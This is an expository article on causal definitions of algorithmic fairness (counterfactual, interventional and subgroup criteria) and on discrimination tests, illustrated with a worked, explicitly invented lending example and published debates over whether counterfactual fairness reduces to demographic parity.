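# Counterfactual and interventional definitions of subgroup fairness, and marginal outcome tests

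## Groups, decisions and the causal questions one can ask about them

Counterfactual and interventional definitions of subgroup fairness are conditions for judging whether a decision process, such as a bank's lending rule, treats groups of people fairly. Both concern the causal effect of group membership on a decision, which can differ from the observed difference in decisions between groups. A counterfactual definition compares a person's actual treatment with the treatment the same person would have received as a member of another group. An interventional definition compares average treatment in a population, or part of one, under different settings of group membership. Subgroup fairness requires the condition to hold for many groups at once, including intersections such as women over 60 of one race. Marginal outcome tests come from economics. An economist who runs one checks whether people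 whom the decision-maker only just approved turn out equally well in each group.

A lending rule can meet one of these fairness criteria and fail another, so their exact definitions matter. The criteria share a few ideas from statistics and causal inference.

### Groups, decisions and outcomes

The protected attribute, written A, is the group membership at issue. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, take the usual list from anti-discrimination law: race, ethnicity, gender, religion, age, disability, sexual orientation and so on. With two groups, A is 0 or 1. For intersections, A has one value for each combination. Finer groups contain fewer people, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that in small intersectional groups, standard fairness measures often flag violations that are essentially noise.

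The records often lack A. US law restricts most lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with mortgages the main exception, so analysts have to guess it, and the gap they measure can depend on how they guess. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites small-business loan data in which the racial gap in approvals was 1.4 percentage points with race inferred from surnames and addresses, and 2.3 points with race inferred from images.

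The decision, D, equals 1 when it is favourable (loan, release, job) and 0 otherwise. The outcome, Y, is what happens later, with Y = 1 for a good outcome such as repaying the loan. X stands for whatever else the decision-maker can see about the person.

A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Every applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if approved and Y(0) if refused, but we observe only one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of college admissions, where Y records whether the applicant eventually earns a degree. In this example, Y(0) can be 1 because a rejected applicant may graduate from another college. In lending, the quantity of interest is nearly always Y(1), whether the applicant would repay if given the loan, which lenders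 cannot observe for the applicants they refuse.

Connecting potential outcomes to data requires assuming that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision actually taken, or Y = Y(D). In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this assumption consistency and point out that it presumes a well-defined treatment. A loan at 6 percent interest and a loan at 30 percent are hardly the same treatment, so "would she repay if approved?" has no single answer unless the question specifies the terms. The usual set-up also assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on decisions about other people.

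Similarly, D(a) is the decision a person would receive if their protected attribute were a. Y(d) describes how a loan affects a borrower, while D(a) describes how group membership affects the borrower's chance of getting one. Nilforoshan and colleagues divide causal definitions of fairness in roughly this way. Some definitions limit the effect of A on D. Others compare people who have the same potential outcomes, for instance by requiring a college to admit the same share of applicants from each race among those who would graduate if admitted.

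### Seeing, doing and imagining

Defining D(a) for a particular person requires an account of how A affects D, which a structural causal model provides. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as having four parts: unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over them, the variables of interest, and one equation for each variable of interest. Each equation determines its variable from that variable's direct causes and some of the background variables. Once the background variables have values, so do all the variables of interest. The model represents a person as one setting of the background variables.

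An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation that normally determines A with A = a and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This affects variables downstream of A but not those upstream. The definition only makes sense if the other equations would in fact stay the same, an assumption that Wang and colleagues call autonomy. This assumption can fail. For example, giving a patient a drug may also change how the patient reports symptoms.

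Given a model, one can ask three kinds of question, and an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

- What does one observe? Of the patients who took the drug, 74 percent survive; of those who did not, 32 percent. In symbols, these are P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | X = 0), where X is here the drug.
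- What would follow from an intervention? If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 percent would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40 percent would. These are P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). The drug looked good only because the people who got it were mostly people who would have done well anyway.
- What would have happened to these particular patients? Among those who went without the drug and died, about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it.

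The observed comparison is confounded because resistance affects both who takes the drug and who survives. A cause is unconfounded when no such common factor affects both it and its outcome. Observing the cause and intervening to set it then give the same answer. Random assignment ensures this, but in observational studies analysts typically have to assume it, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics.

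The difference between doing and imagining is subtler, and Wang and colleagues borrow an example to illustrate it. A player is offered $10,000 for guessing a coin flip correctly, guesses heads and loses. On average, guessing heads is no better or worse than guessing tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But this coin came up tails, so guessing tails would have won this player $10,000. To answer the counterfactual question, we use what happened (the loss) to infer a background factor (how the coin landed), then rerun the episode with only the guess changed.

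Counterfactual answers depend more on the model than interventional ones do. An experiment can show how people fare on average with and without a treatment, but it can never show both outcomes for one person. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that two sets of equations can therefore predict the same result for every experiment but imply different answers about what would have happened to an individual.

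In lending, the observational question is whether two groups get loans at the same rate. The interventional question is what the approval rate would be if everyone belonged to group 1, or if everyone belonged to group 0. The counterfactual question is whether a particular applicant whom the bank refused would have got the loan if she had belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness requires that she would still have been refused.

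### Criteria that need no causal model

Much of the literature on algorithmic fairness stays with what one can observe. Its many criteria mostly descend from three.

The criterion of equal decision rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, holds when the favourable decision is equally common in every group: P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1). The criterion of equal error rates, or equalised odds, holds when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their group: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1. (In lending, Y has to mean Y(1) here because refused applicants have no loan to repay.) Calibration is a property of a score. It holds when people with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome in every group: P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = 1). If the score is itself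 a probability, 0.7 should mean a 70 percent chance in every group (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

The criterion of equal decision rates has the closest ties to practice, through the four-fifths rule of US employment enforcement. If an employer selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 74 percent, which is below the rule's 80 percent threshold and counts as a warning sign. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that this has only ever been a rule of thumb, that courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test, and that it takes no account of sample size. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women fails with the same ratio as one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, though one different hire at the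 small firm would have closed or reversed the gap.

Calibration can fail even when a model excludes the protected attribute. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose model excluded race and gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Including race and gender as inputs would have corrected both errors, but it would also have broken fair-lending law as the audit describes it. That law is changing, so older summaries of it may be out of date. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which consumer groups call a new federal rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act a drastic turn from decades of interpretation.

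Calibration and equal error rates also conflict. The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS's error rates differed by race, and the vendor, Northpointe, correctly replied that the score was calibrated. Loftus and colleagues recount later proofs that no score can satisfy both conditions except in special cases, chiefly when prediction is perfect or the groups have identical rates of the outcome.

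The most important limitation for what follows is that statistical measures alone cannot tell apart the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) show in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are the standard example. The university admitted about 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Yet individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women had applied in greater proportion to the most selective departments. Committees that marked women down could have produced a gap of the same size. That would have been a direct effect of sex on the decision, with the department held fixed, whereas an effect through the choice of department is indirect. The criterion of equal decision rates does not distinguish the two. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic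 Parity, and Other Observations*, accordingly places it on the bottom rung of the ladder of causal questions and counterfactual fairness on the top rung.

### The benchmark test and what it leaves out

Researchers who study discrimination have long known that raw gaps between groups can mislead, so they usually adjust for other characteristics. A benchmark test compares decision rates between groups, with or without such adjustment. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes a lending version in which an analyst compares approval rates for Black and White applicants with the same credit score, income and savings, usually by regression. If a gap remains, the analyst suspects discrimination.

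The regression can mislead if the data lack something the lender legitimately knew. If applicants with the same recorded income differ in their cash reserves, and reserves differ by group, the regression will attribute the effect of reserves to group membership. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an older name for it, the qualified pool problem, in which the analyst wants approval rates among qualified applicants but does not know which applicants are qualified.

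Mortgage lending shows how much the choice of control variables can matter. In 2018 and 2019, US lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data to adjust for credit scores, debts, loan sizes relative to property values, and the recommendations of government underwriting software that cannot use race. They found a remaining gap of 2 percentage points. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, made a similar comparison using over 30 million applications in the public files, which omit credit scores, and found a gap of 7.8 points. The missing credit scores are a likely reason for the larger gap, but the studies also cover different years, which may account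 for some of the difference.

Even the 2-point gap may overstate discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues found that the race-blind software still recommended approval less often for minority applicants than for White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Since the software had no access to race, it must have used information the researchers could not see. They then ranked lenders by how strict they were with White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had gaps close to zero. One would expect this pattern if hidden risk factors explained part of the gap, so it is indirect but fairly persuasive evidence that they do.

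Adjusting for too many variables can also mislead. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes this error as included-variable bias. Suppose a lender turns down people from certain postcodes for no good reason, and the postcodes track race. Adjusting for postcode makes the racial gap disappear from the estimate, which hides the harm. Coots and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an audit adjusts for every input to an algorithm that never uses race. The audit will correctly find no direct effect of race, however badly the algorithm misjudges one group's risk. Choosing what to adjust for is therefore a causal judgement, usually an unstated one. The outcome test, economists' main alternative, compares how approved people turned out rather than comparing decision rates.

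### An invented lending example

A small example makes it possible to compare the definitions on the same applicants. All its numbers are invented.

Applicants belong to group 0 or group 1. Each has a level of thrift, U, which the bank cannot observe and which is spread evenly between 500 and 700 in both groups. The bank sees a credit score, S. In group 0 the score equals thrift. In group 1 it is 30 points lower at the same thrift, because members of that group have had fewer opportunities to build a credit record. The score equation is therefore

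S = U − 30A,

and scores run from 500 to 700 in group 0 and from 470 to 670 in group 1.

An applicant with a score of 600 would repay with probability 0.70 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1. In both groups the chance rises by 0.002 for each extra point, so that

P(Y(1) = 1 | S, A) = 0.70 + 0.002 × (S − 600) − 0.10A.

A second background factor, luck, determines whether a given borrower repays. The score is miscalibrated because borrowers in group 1 are 10 percentage points less likely to repay than borrowers in group 0 with the same score. If the bank lent to everybody, 70 percent of group 0 and 54 percent of group 1 would repay.

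Group membership is unconfounded, meaning that nothing that determines a person's group also affects their thrift or luck. Under this strong assumption, the average score in each group (600 and 570) is also the average that would result if everyone were assigned to that group. We can also work out individual counterfactuals. An applicant in group 0 with a score of 620 must have thrift of 620, and would have scored 590 in group 1.

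The bank considers three rules, each of which approves applicants at or above a cut-off score.

| Rule | Cut-off, group 0 | Cut-off, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | 600 | 650 | 50% | 10% |
| Group-blind | 625 | 625 | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Counterfactually fair | 640 | 610 | 30% | 30% |

The equal-risk rule puts each group's cut-off where the chance of repayment is 70 percent. The group-blind rule uses the same cut-off for both groups. The counterfactually fair rule sets the cut-offs 30 points apart, to match the effect of group membership on the score. Scores are spread evenly within each group, so a group's approval rate is the share of its range above the cut-off. Under the equal-risk rule, for example, group 1's approved scores run from 650 to 670, which is 20 of the 200 points in its range, or 10 percent. If the two groups are the same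 size, every rule approves 30 percent of applicants overall, so the bank's choice of rule changes who gets loans but not how many it makes.

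## Counterfactual fairness: the same person in another group

The standard form of the counterfactual criterion comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to a person if that person would have received the same decision as a member of another group, with every effect of the change in membership carried through. In symbols, a rule is counterfactually fair if

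P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

for all recorded characteristics x and all groups a and a′. Both sides are about the same people, namely those who really are in group a and really have characteristics x. The left side is their actual chance of a favourable decision, and the right side is the chance they would have had in group a′. The condition X = x only picks out who these people are. It does not hold X at x in the alternative world, where their characteristics might have been different too.

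Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness for predictions, such as a forecast of an applicant's grades. Silva, a coauthor, has since stressed that a prediction is only one part of a decision. The invented lending rules turn a score directly into a decision, so the definition applies to them without changes.

### Computing the counterfactual

Finding the right side of the equation takes three steps:

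1. Use the person's record to infer their background factors.
2. Replace the equation for the protected attribute with the alternative value.
3. Run the remaining equations forward, with the same background factors, to get the person's other characteristics and the decision.

An applicant in group 1 who scores 610 has a thrift of 640, since S = U − 30A. If A were 0 and her thrift were the same, she would score 640. Under the group-blind rule, with its cut-off of 625, the bank refuses her but would have accepted her in group 0, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. If the bank instead approved everyone with thrift of at least 640, it would approve her in either group. This is the counterfactually fair rule. Because thrift equals S + 30A, the bank can apply it using score cut-offs of 640 in group 0 and 610 in group 1.

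| Rule | Her decision in group 1 (score 610) | Her decision in group 0 (score 640) | Share of each group whose decision would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-risk | Refused | Approved | 40% |
| Group-blind | Refused | Approved | 15% |
| Counterfactually fair | Approved | Approved | 0% |

An auditor can count such changes across all applicants. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses two measures: the share of refused people whom the model would have accepted in the other group, and the share of accepted people whom it would have refused. If the groups are equal in size, these shares are about 11 percent and 25 percent for the group-blind rule.

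The example is easy because each score corresponds to one level of thrift. More often, several combinations of background factors could have produced the same record, so the first step gives a probability distribution over them. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, emphasise that the three steps need every equation in the model and the distribution of every background factor, not just a diagram of which variables affect which.

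### Why deleting the attribute does not suffice

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly. Changing A does not change these variables, so the decision stays the same. A rule can also use variables that A does affect if the effects cancel out, as they do in S + 30A.

Deleting A from the inputs achieves less, because the other inputs still reflect the effects of group membership. The group-blind rule ignores A, but the missing 30 points still count against group 1. Kusner and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars, while members of one race prefer red cars for reasons unrelated to how they drive. An insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges members of that race, although they have no more accidents than anyone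 else.

In this case, adding race to the model solves the problem. Let U be aggression, let X = αA + βU describe the preference for red cars, and let Y = γU be the accident rate. A least-squares regression of Y on both X and A gives the prediction

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A.

Substituting for X leaves γU, which does not include race. The coefficient on race subtracts exactly what race contributed to the choice of car, which a regression on X alone cannot do.

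Including the attribute is not a general remedy, though, because the outcome may depend on it as well. In the lending example, substituting S = U − 30A into the repayment equation gives

P(Y(1) = 1 | U, A) = 0.70 + 0.002 × (U − 600) − 0.16A.

At the same level of thrift, borrowers in group 1 are 16 percentage points less likely to repay. A lender that predicts repayment as accurately as it can from S and A will use the equal-risk rule, which does worst of the three rules on this criterion. Kusner and colleagues accept this result, arguing that if group membership lowers people's chances in ways outside their control, the lender should base its predictions on factors that membership does not cause.

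Silva acknowledges that this may not help the borrower, who still faces the worse odds after getting the loan. He suggests that society should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for lenders. That seems reasonable, but it is a separate policy, and a bank can adopt the criterion without it.

Requiring counterfactual fairness can also make predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex affect both college grades and test scores, so no recorded variable could be used directly in a counterfactually fair model. One of their models therefore assumed a hidden variable, knowledge, that affects grades and test scores and is independent of race and sex. Another used the part of each student's grades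 and test scores that race and sex did not predict. The root mean squared error was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. They checked fairness on counterfactual students generated from the hidden-knowledge model itself, so the check assumes that this model is right and gives no evidence that it is.

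### Stricter and looser versions

The definition compares probabilities. A stricter version, which Kusner and colleagues discuss in their supplement, requires the decision itself to be the same:

P(D(a) = D(a′) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

A bank that tosses a coin for each applicant, with a separate toss in each world, meets the first version and fails the second. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, causal criteria can leave a decision-maker with few options other than a lottery. The two versions coincide when a rule computes a definite decision from the recorded characteristics and the attribute, because the left side of the original definition is then 0 or 1 and the right side has to match it.

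The versions can also disagree when a decision-maker sees something that the records lack. In an example adapted from *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), half of all people are charming, whatever their height, and an employer favours short people who are charming and tall people who are not. If the records don't include charm, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being favoured at either height. The averaged definition therefore holds, even though a change of height would reverse the result for every person.

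Plečko and Bareinboim object that the averaged definition is not about individuals. Silva replies that it still compares people with themselves, and that the cases where the versions differ are practically useless. That is a good answer for a predictor that someone is designing, but the objection is stronger for an audit of loan officers, who may notice things that no file records. The objection does not apply when the record determines the background factors exactly, as credit scores do in the lending example, because the counterfactual is then a single value, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*.

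Neither version compares different people with the same record. Suppose two applicants both score 620, but the one in group 0 has thrift of 620 and the one in group 1 has thrift of 650. The counterfactually fair rule refuses the first and approves the second, so a benchmark test that adjusts for credit score would indicate discrimination against group 0. But each applicant would have received the same decision in the other group.

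Some authors use "counterfactual fairness" for a test that changes the attribute and holds everything else constant. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the criterion this way, along with a score that counts how many people's predictions would change. This test can reverse which rule passes. With credit scores held fixed, changing a person's group never changes the group-blind rule's decision, but it changes 15 percent of the counterfactually fair rule's decisions in each group. A claim that a model is "counterfactually fair" therefore means little without knowing which characteristics the test allowed to change.

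Karvanen and colleagues propose an intermediate definition, which holds fixed the other recorded variables that directly affect the outcome. In hiring, a change of gender could then alter an applicant's given name but not her education. This is one of a family of path-specific definitions, which permit some routes from the attribute to the decision and forbid others. Such definitions are useful because the original criterion concerns only the total effect, which can hide two effects that offset each other. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim that Silva discusses, employees of one gender perform one unit better, and the employer pays the other gender one unit extra for the same performance. Gender has no total effect on pay, so the pay satisfies the criterion. Silva would remedy this with a path-specific version.

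### Does the criterion amount to equal decision rates?

The counterfactually fair rule approves 30 percent of each group because it depends only on thrift, which has the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter argue more generally that counterfactual fairness and equal decision rates are basically the same thing. If so, the causal model would be a laborious way to reach a simple statistical condition.

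The first half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates. They reason that a counterfactually fair rule depends on background factors that have the same distribution in every group, so its decisions must also have the same distribution in every group.

The second half goes from equal rates to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any rule with equal rates, define its output as the background factor, u, and define a new rule that returns u. Because the rates are equal, u is independent of group membership, as they require of a background factor. Because the new rule depends only on u, changing the attribute does not change the decision. They call this modification trivial and acknowledge that they are choosing the causal model themselves.

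Silva objects to that choice. Calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything, and a model built from the rule's own output contains no information about what would have happened to a real applicant in another group. He gives a counterexample. Suppose that a characteristic X follows a normal distribution in each group, and let X(0) and X(1) be the values that one person would have in group 0 and in group 1. Consider the prediction

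(X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation in the person's own group. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies the equal-rates condition. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between X(0) and X(1). If both means are 0 and both standard deviations are 1, a person in group 0 with X = x would have had a value in group 1 centred on ρx, with variance 1 − ρ². Only if ρ = 1 is that value certain to be x. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so the data do not reveal ρ.

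An altered version of the lending example illustrates the same point. In the original, membership of group 1 lowers everyone's score by 30 points. Suppose instead that scores in group 1 followed S = 1170 − U, so that the people who would score highest in group 0 would score lowest in group 1. Scores in group 1 would still run evenly from 470 to 670, the bank would still approve 30 percent of each group with cut-offs of 640 and 610, and its records would look the same as before. But an applicant in group 1 who scored 610 would have thrift of 560, and the bank would have refused her in group 0. It would also have refused everyone else it approved in group 1. A complete reversal is absurd as an account of credit scoring, but some reshuffling is quite plausible, and equal approval rates cannot rule it out.

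The first half of the argument is sounder, but it also assumes that the rule uses only factors independent of group membership. Kusner and colleagues mention a case where this assumption fails. If only an applicant's own race counts as protected, a rule may use the race of the applicant's mother, because changing a person's race in the model does not change their mother's. Such a rule is formally counterfactually fair but could produce very unequal rates. They would attribute this to an incomplete list of protected attributes, which should also include the mother's race.

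A more practical difficulty is that datasets contain only some people. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, note that the usual models treat group membership as if it were randomly assigned. This is roughly believable for sex at birth in a whole population. Among law school applicants, it implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all have gone to college, taken the admission test and had the same mix of characteristics as the women who did apply. That would almost certainly have been false in the 1950s.

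Selection of this kind can badly mislead a lender. Suppose that people in group 1 apply for loans only if their thrift is at least 600. Their scores then run from 570 to 670 and average 620, compared with 600 in group 0. An analyst who assumes that thrift is independent of group among applicants would conclude that membership of group 1 raises scores by 20 points, when it actually lowers them by 30. A model based on that conclusion would adjust scores in the wrong direction. The counterfactually fair rule, which approves applicants with thrift of 640 or more, would approve 60 percent of applicants from group 1 and 30 percent from group 0.

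Fawkes and colleagues make a similar point about law school applicants with a severe disability. Those who manage to apply are probably exceptional, yet the usual models treat them as equivalent to average applicants without the disability. Silva answers that counterfactual fairness would rank such an applicant at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score. He is right if the model correctly describes how the disability affects scores, but Fawkes and colleagues were criticizing the models that people actually fit.

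Rosenblatt and Witter's result still gives a simple check. If the independence assumption holds, a rule that produces unequal rates is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of Berkeley's admissions without confounding. Passing the check, however, is weak evidence of fairness. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that could equalise admission rates by admitting only those women who had faced fewer barriers. Even after Silva's reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the claim of full equivalence as an established result.

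### Counterfactuals when the equations are unknown

Few analysts could write down the equation that produces a credit score. Methods that don't use such an equation have to substitute something else, which changes the definition of a person's counterfactual.

One way to estimate a counterfactual score is to match ranks across groups. An applicant scoring 610 in group 1 is at the 70th percentile of her group, and the 70th percentile of group 0 is 640, which is her true counterfactual score. The method works here because membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount. It would fail if membership changed the order of people's scores. It would also fail if only the thriftier members of group 1 applied, because 610 would then be the 40th percentile of her group's applicants, and the matching score in group 0 would be 580.

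Rosenblatt and Witter tested two simple methods of this kind on the law school data, converting each student's rank within their own group into the same rank in the whole population. Both equalised the distributions of predictions, with errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of the hidden-knowledge model. The results show that equal rates can be achieved with little loss of accuracy, but not that the ranks are the right counterfactuals.

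Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, compare ranks only among people of equal ability. They assume that each student has an underlying ability, v, that is independent of group and can be worked out from the student's record and group. The record also reflects noise, such as a neighbour who disturbs the student's homework. To form a counterfactual, they keep v, change the group and draw fresh noise. The counterfactual record is a random draw from the records of students in the other group with the same ability.

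This departs from the standard three steps, which would keep the noisy neighbour in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. Generali Lince and colleagues deliberately redraw the noise so that bad luck averages out. Oddly, a student's "counterfactual" in her own group can therefore differ from her actual record.

On this reading, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a conditional form of equal rates: among people of the same ability, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. The most accurate prediction that meets the condition has an explicit formula,

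fair prediction = Σ w(s) × Q(r | v, s), summed over groups s.

Here r is the student's rank, by ordinary predicted grade, among members of their own group with ability v. Q(r | v, s) is the predicted grade at that rank among members of group s with the same ability, and w(s) is the group's share of the population. Suppose girls and boys are equally large groups, and a girl with a predicted grade of 12 is at the 70th percentile among girls of her ability. If the boy at the 70th percentile among boys of that ability has a predicted grade of 14, both receive 13. The formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. For single numbers, matching ranks minimizes the average squared distance moved.

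In artificial data where ability raised a recorded feature in one group and lowered it in the other, a method that equalised the overall distributions left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness, while the conditional method left almost none. On the law school data, the conditional method cut measured unfairness to about 1 percent of the original when the researchers estimated ability with a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues, but only to 20 percent when they used a neural network. The method also needs a lot of data, since its guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving that limit takes about eight times as many people.

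Because the method redraws the noise, it doesn't need to determine what a particular student's record would have been, and so it avoids Silva's unknown correlation. It depends heavily on v instead. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate of ability still contains some information about group membership.

Another approach uses real people as counterfactuals. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, matches applicants with their nearest neighbours on merit and checks whether explanations of the model's decisions are consistent across groups. This needs no causal diagram, but group membership must not have distorted the measure of merit. If merit were measured by credit score, the applicant in group 1 who scored 610 would be matched with someone in group 0 whose thrift was 30 points lower than hers.

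Karvanen and colleagues suggest testing a decision rule under several reasonable causal models and treating a failure under any of them as a sign that the rule is not fair in general. Such failures may be common, because two parties with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same criterion, as Álvarez (2026) observes in *Implementing Causal Perception*. In the lending example, one party might believe that membership of group 1 lowers every score by 30 points and the other that it reverses the order of scores. The bank's records fit both beliefs equally well, so an individual applicant's counterfactual is unidentifiable from those records by the definition in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020).

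## Interventional definitions for groups and subgroups

An interventional definition of fairness compares two averages: the share of people who would receive a favourable decision if everyone belonged to group 0, and the share if everyone belonged to group 1. A decision process meets the population version of the criterion if

P(D = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)).

Unlike counterfactual fairness, this condition does not depend on how any one applicant would have fared in the other group.

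In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) define causal parity as E[D(1) − D(0)] = 0, meaning that group membership has no average effect on the decision. This definition assumes that setting someone's race or sex has a definite meaning, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) warns that causal accounts of discrimination are hard to make both precise and plausible.

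In the lending example, nothing confounds group membership, so the approval rates under intervention equal the observed rates. The counterfactually fair rule meets the criterion, with 30 percent approved under either intervention. The group-blind rule misses it by 15 percentage points and the equal-risk rule by 40.

Observed rates can mislead when there is confounding. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a school system that decides which teachers to fire, and they compare teachers whose classes started the year with low marks to those whose classes started with high marks. The system fires 5.8 percent of each group, so it looks even-handed. But classes with low marks are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the system hardly fires anyone. In rich neighbourhoods, it fires 25 percent of teachers with low-mark classes and about 7 percent of the others. Half the schools are in each kind of neighbourhood,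 so if every teacher had a class with low marks, the system would fire 13 percent of them (the average of 1 percent in poor neighbourhoods and 25 percent in rich ones). If every class had high marks, it would fire 4.4 percent.

The subgroup version applies the same comparison to part of the population:

P(D = 1 | do(A = 0), Z = z) = P(D = 1 | do(A = 1), Z = z).

Here Z = z defines the subgroup, such as applicants over 60. Rahmattalabi and Xiang's conditional version requires equality for every combination of characteristics determined before the intervention.

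### What an average can hide

Any counterfactually fair rule meets the population criterion, because averaging the counterfactual condition over all records and both groups gives equal rates for the whole population. This holds even if group membership is confounded.

The converse fails. Suppose every applicant has a trait T, which is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half, and a lender approves only applicants whose A equals T.

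| Applicants | Approved if all were in group 0 | Approved if all were in group 1 | Effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| T = 1 | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average effect is zero, although changing each applicant's group would reverse every decision. Within the subgroups defined by T, the effects are minus 100 and plus 100 percentage points.

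Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, describe a college that decides admissions in this way and point out that much depends on whether the trait T was recorded. If it was, the subgroup criterion and counterfactual fairness both detect the rule. If it was not, the effects average to zero in every subgroup an analyst could form, and only the stricter version of counterfactual fairness excludes the rule, as in the earlier example of height and charm.

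### Setting other characteristics as well

Salimi and colleagues respond to this problem by intervening on more than the protected attribute. They choose a set of other characteristics, K, and set those too. A rule is K-fair if

P(D = 1 | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(D = 1 | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

for every value k. With K = T, the matching rule fails at once.

Salimi and colleagues reserve the name "interventional fairness" for rules that are K-fair for every possible choice of K, including the empty set, which gives the population criterion. This is much stricter than the population criterion alone, and none of the three lending rules meets it. If we set everyone's credit score to 620, the equal-risk rule approves applicants only in group 0, and the counterfactually fair rule approves them only in group 1. The group-blind rule treats the groups alike at any given score, but it fails the population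 criterion. So the population criterion is weaker than counterfactual fairness, but a counterfactually fair rule can still fail interventional fairness.

Few real decisions would pass this test. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, note that Berkeley's admissions in 1973 would have failed it, since gender affected admission through the choice of department. Both papers therefore let the user declare some characteristics admissible, meaning that group membership may legitimately affect the decision through them. A rule is then "justifiably fair" if it is K-fair for every K that contains all the admissible characteristics. If credit scores are admissible, the group-blind rule is justifiably fair and the other two lending rules are not.

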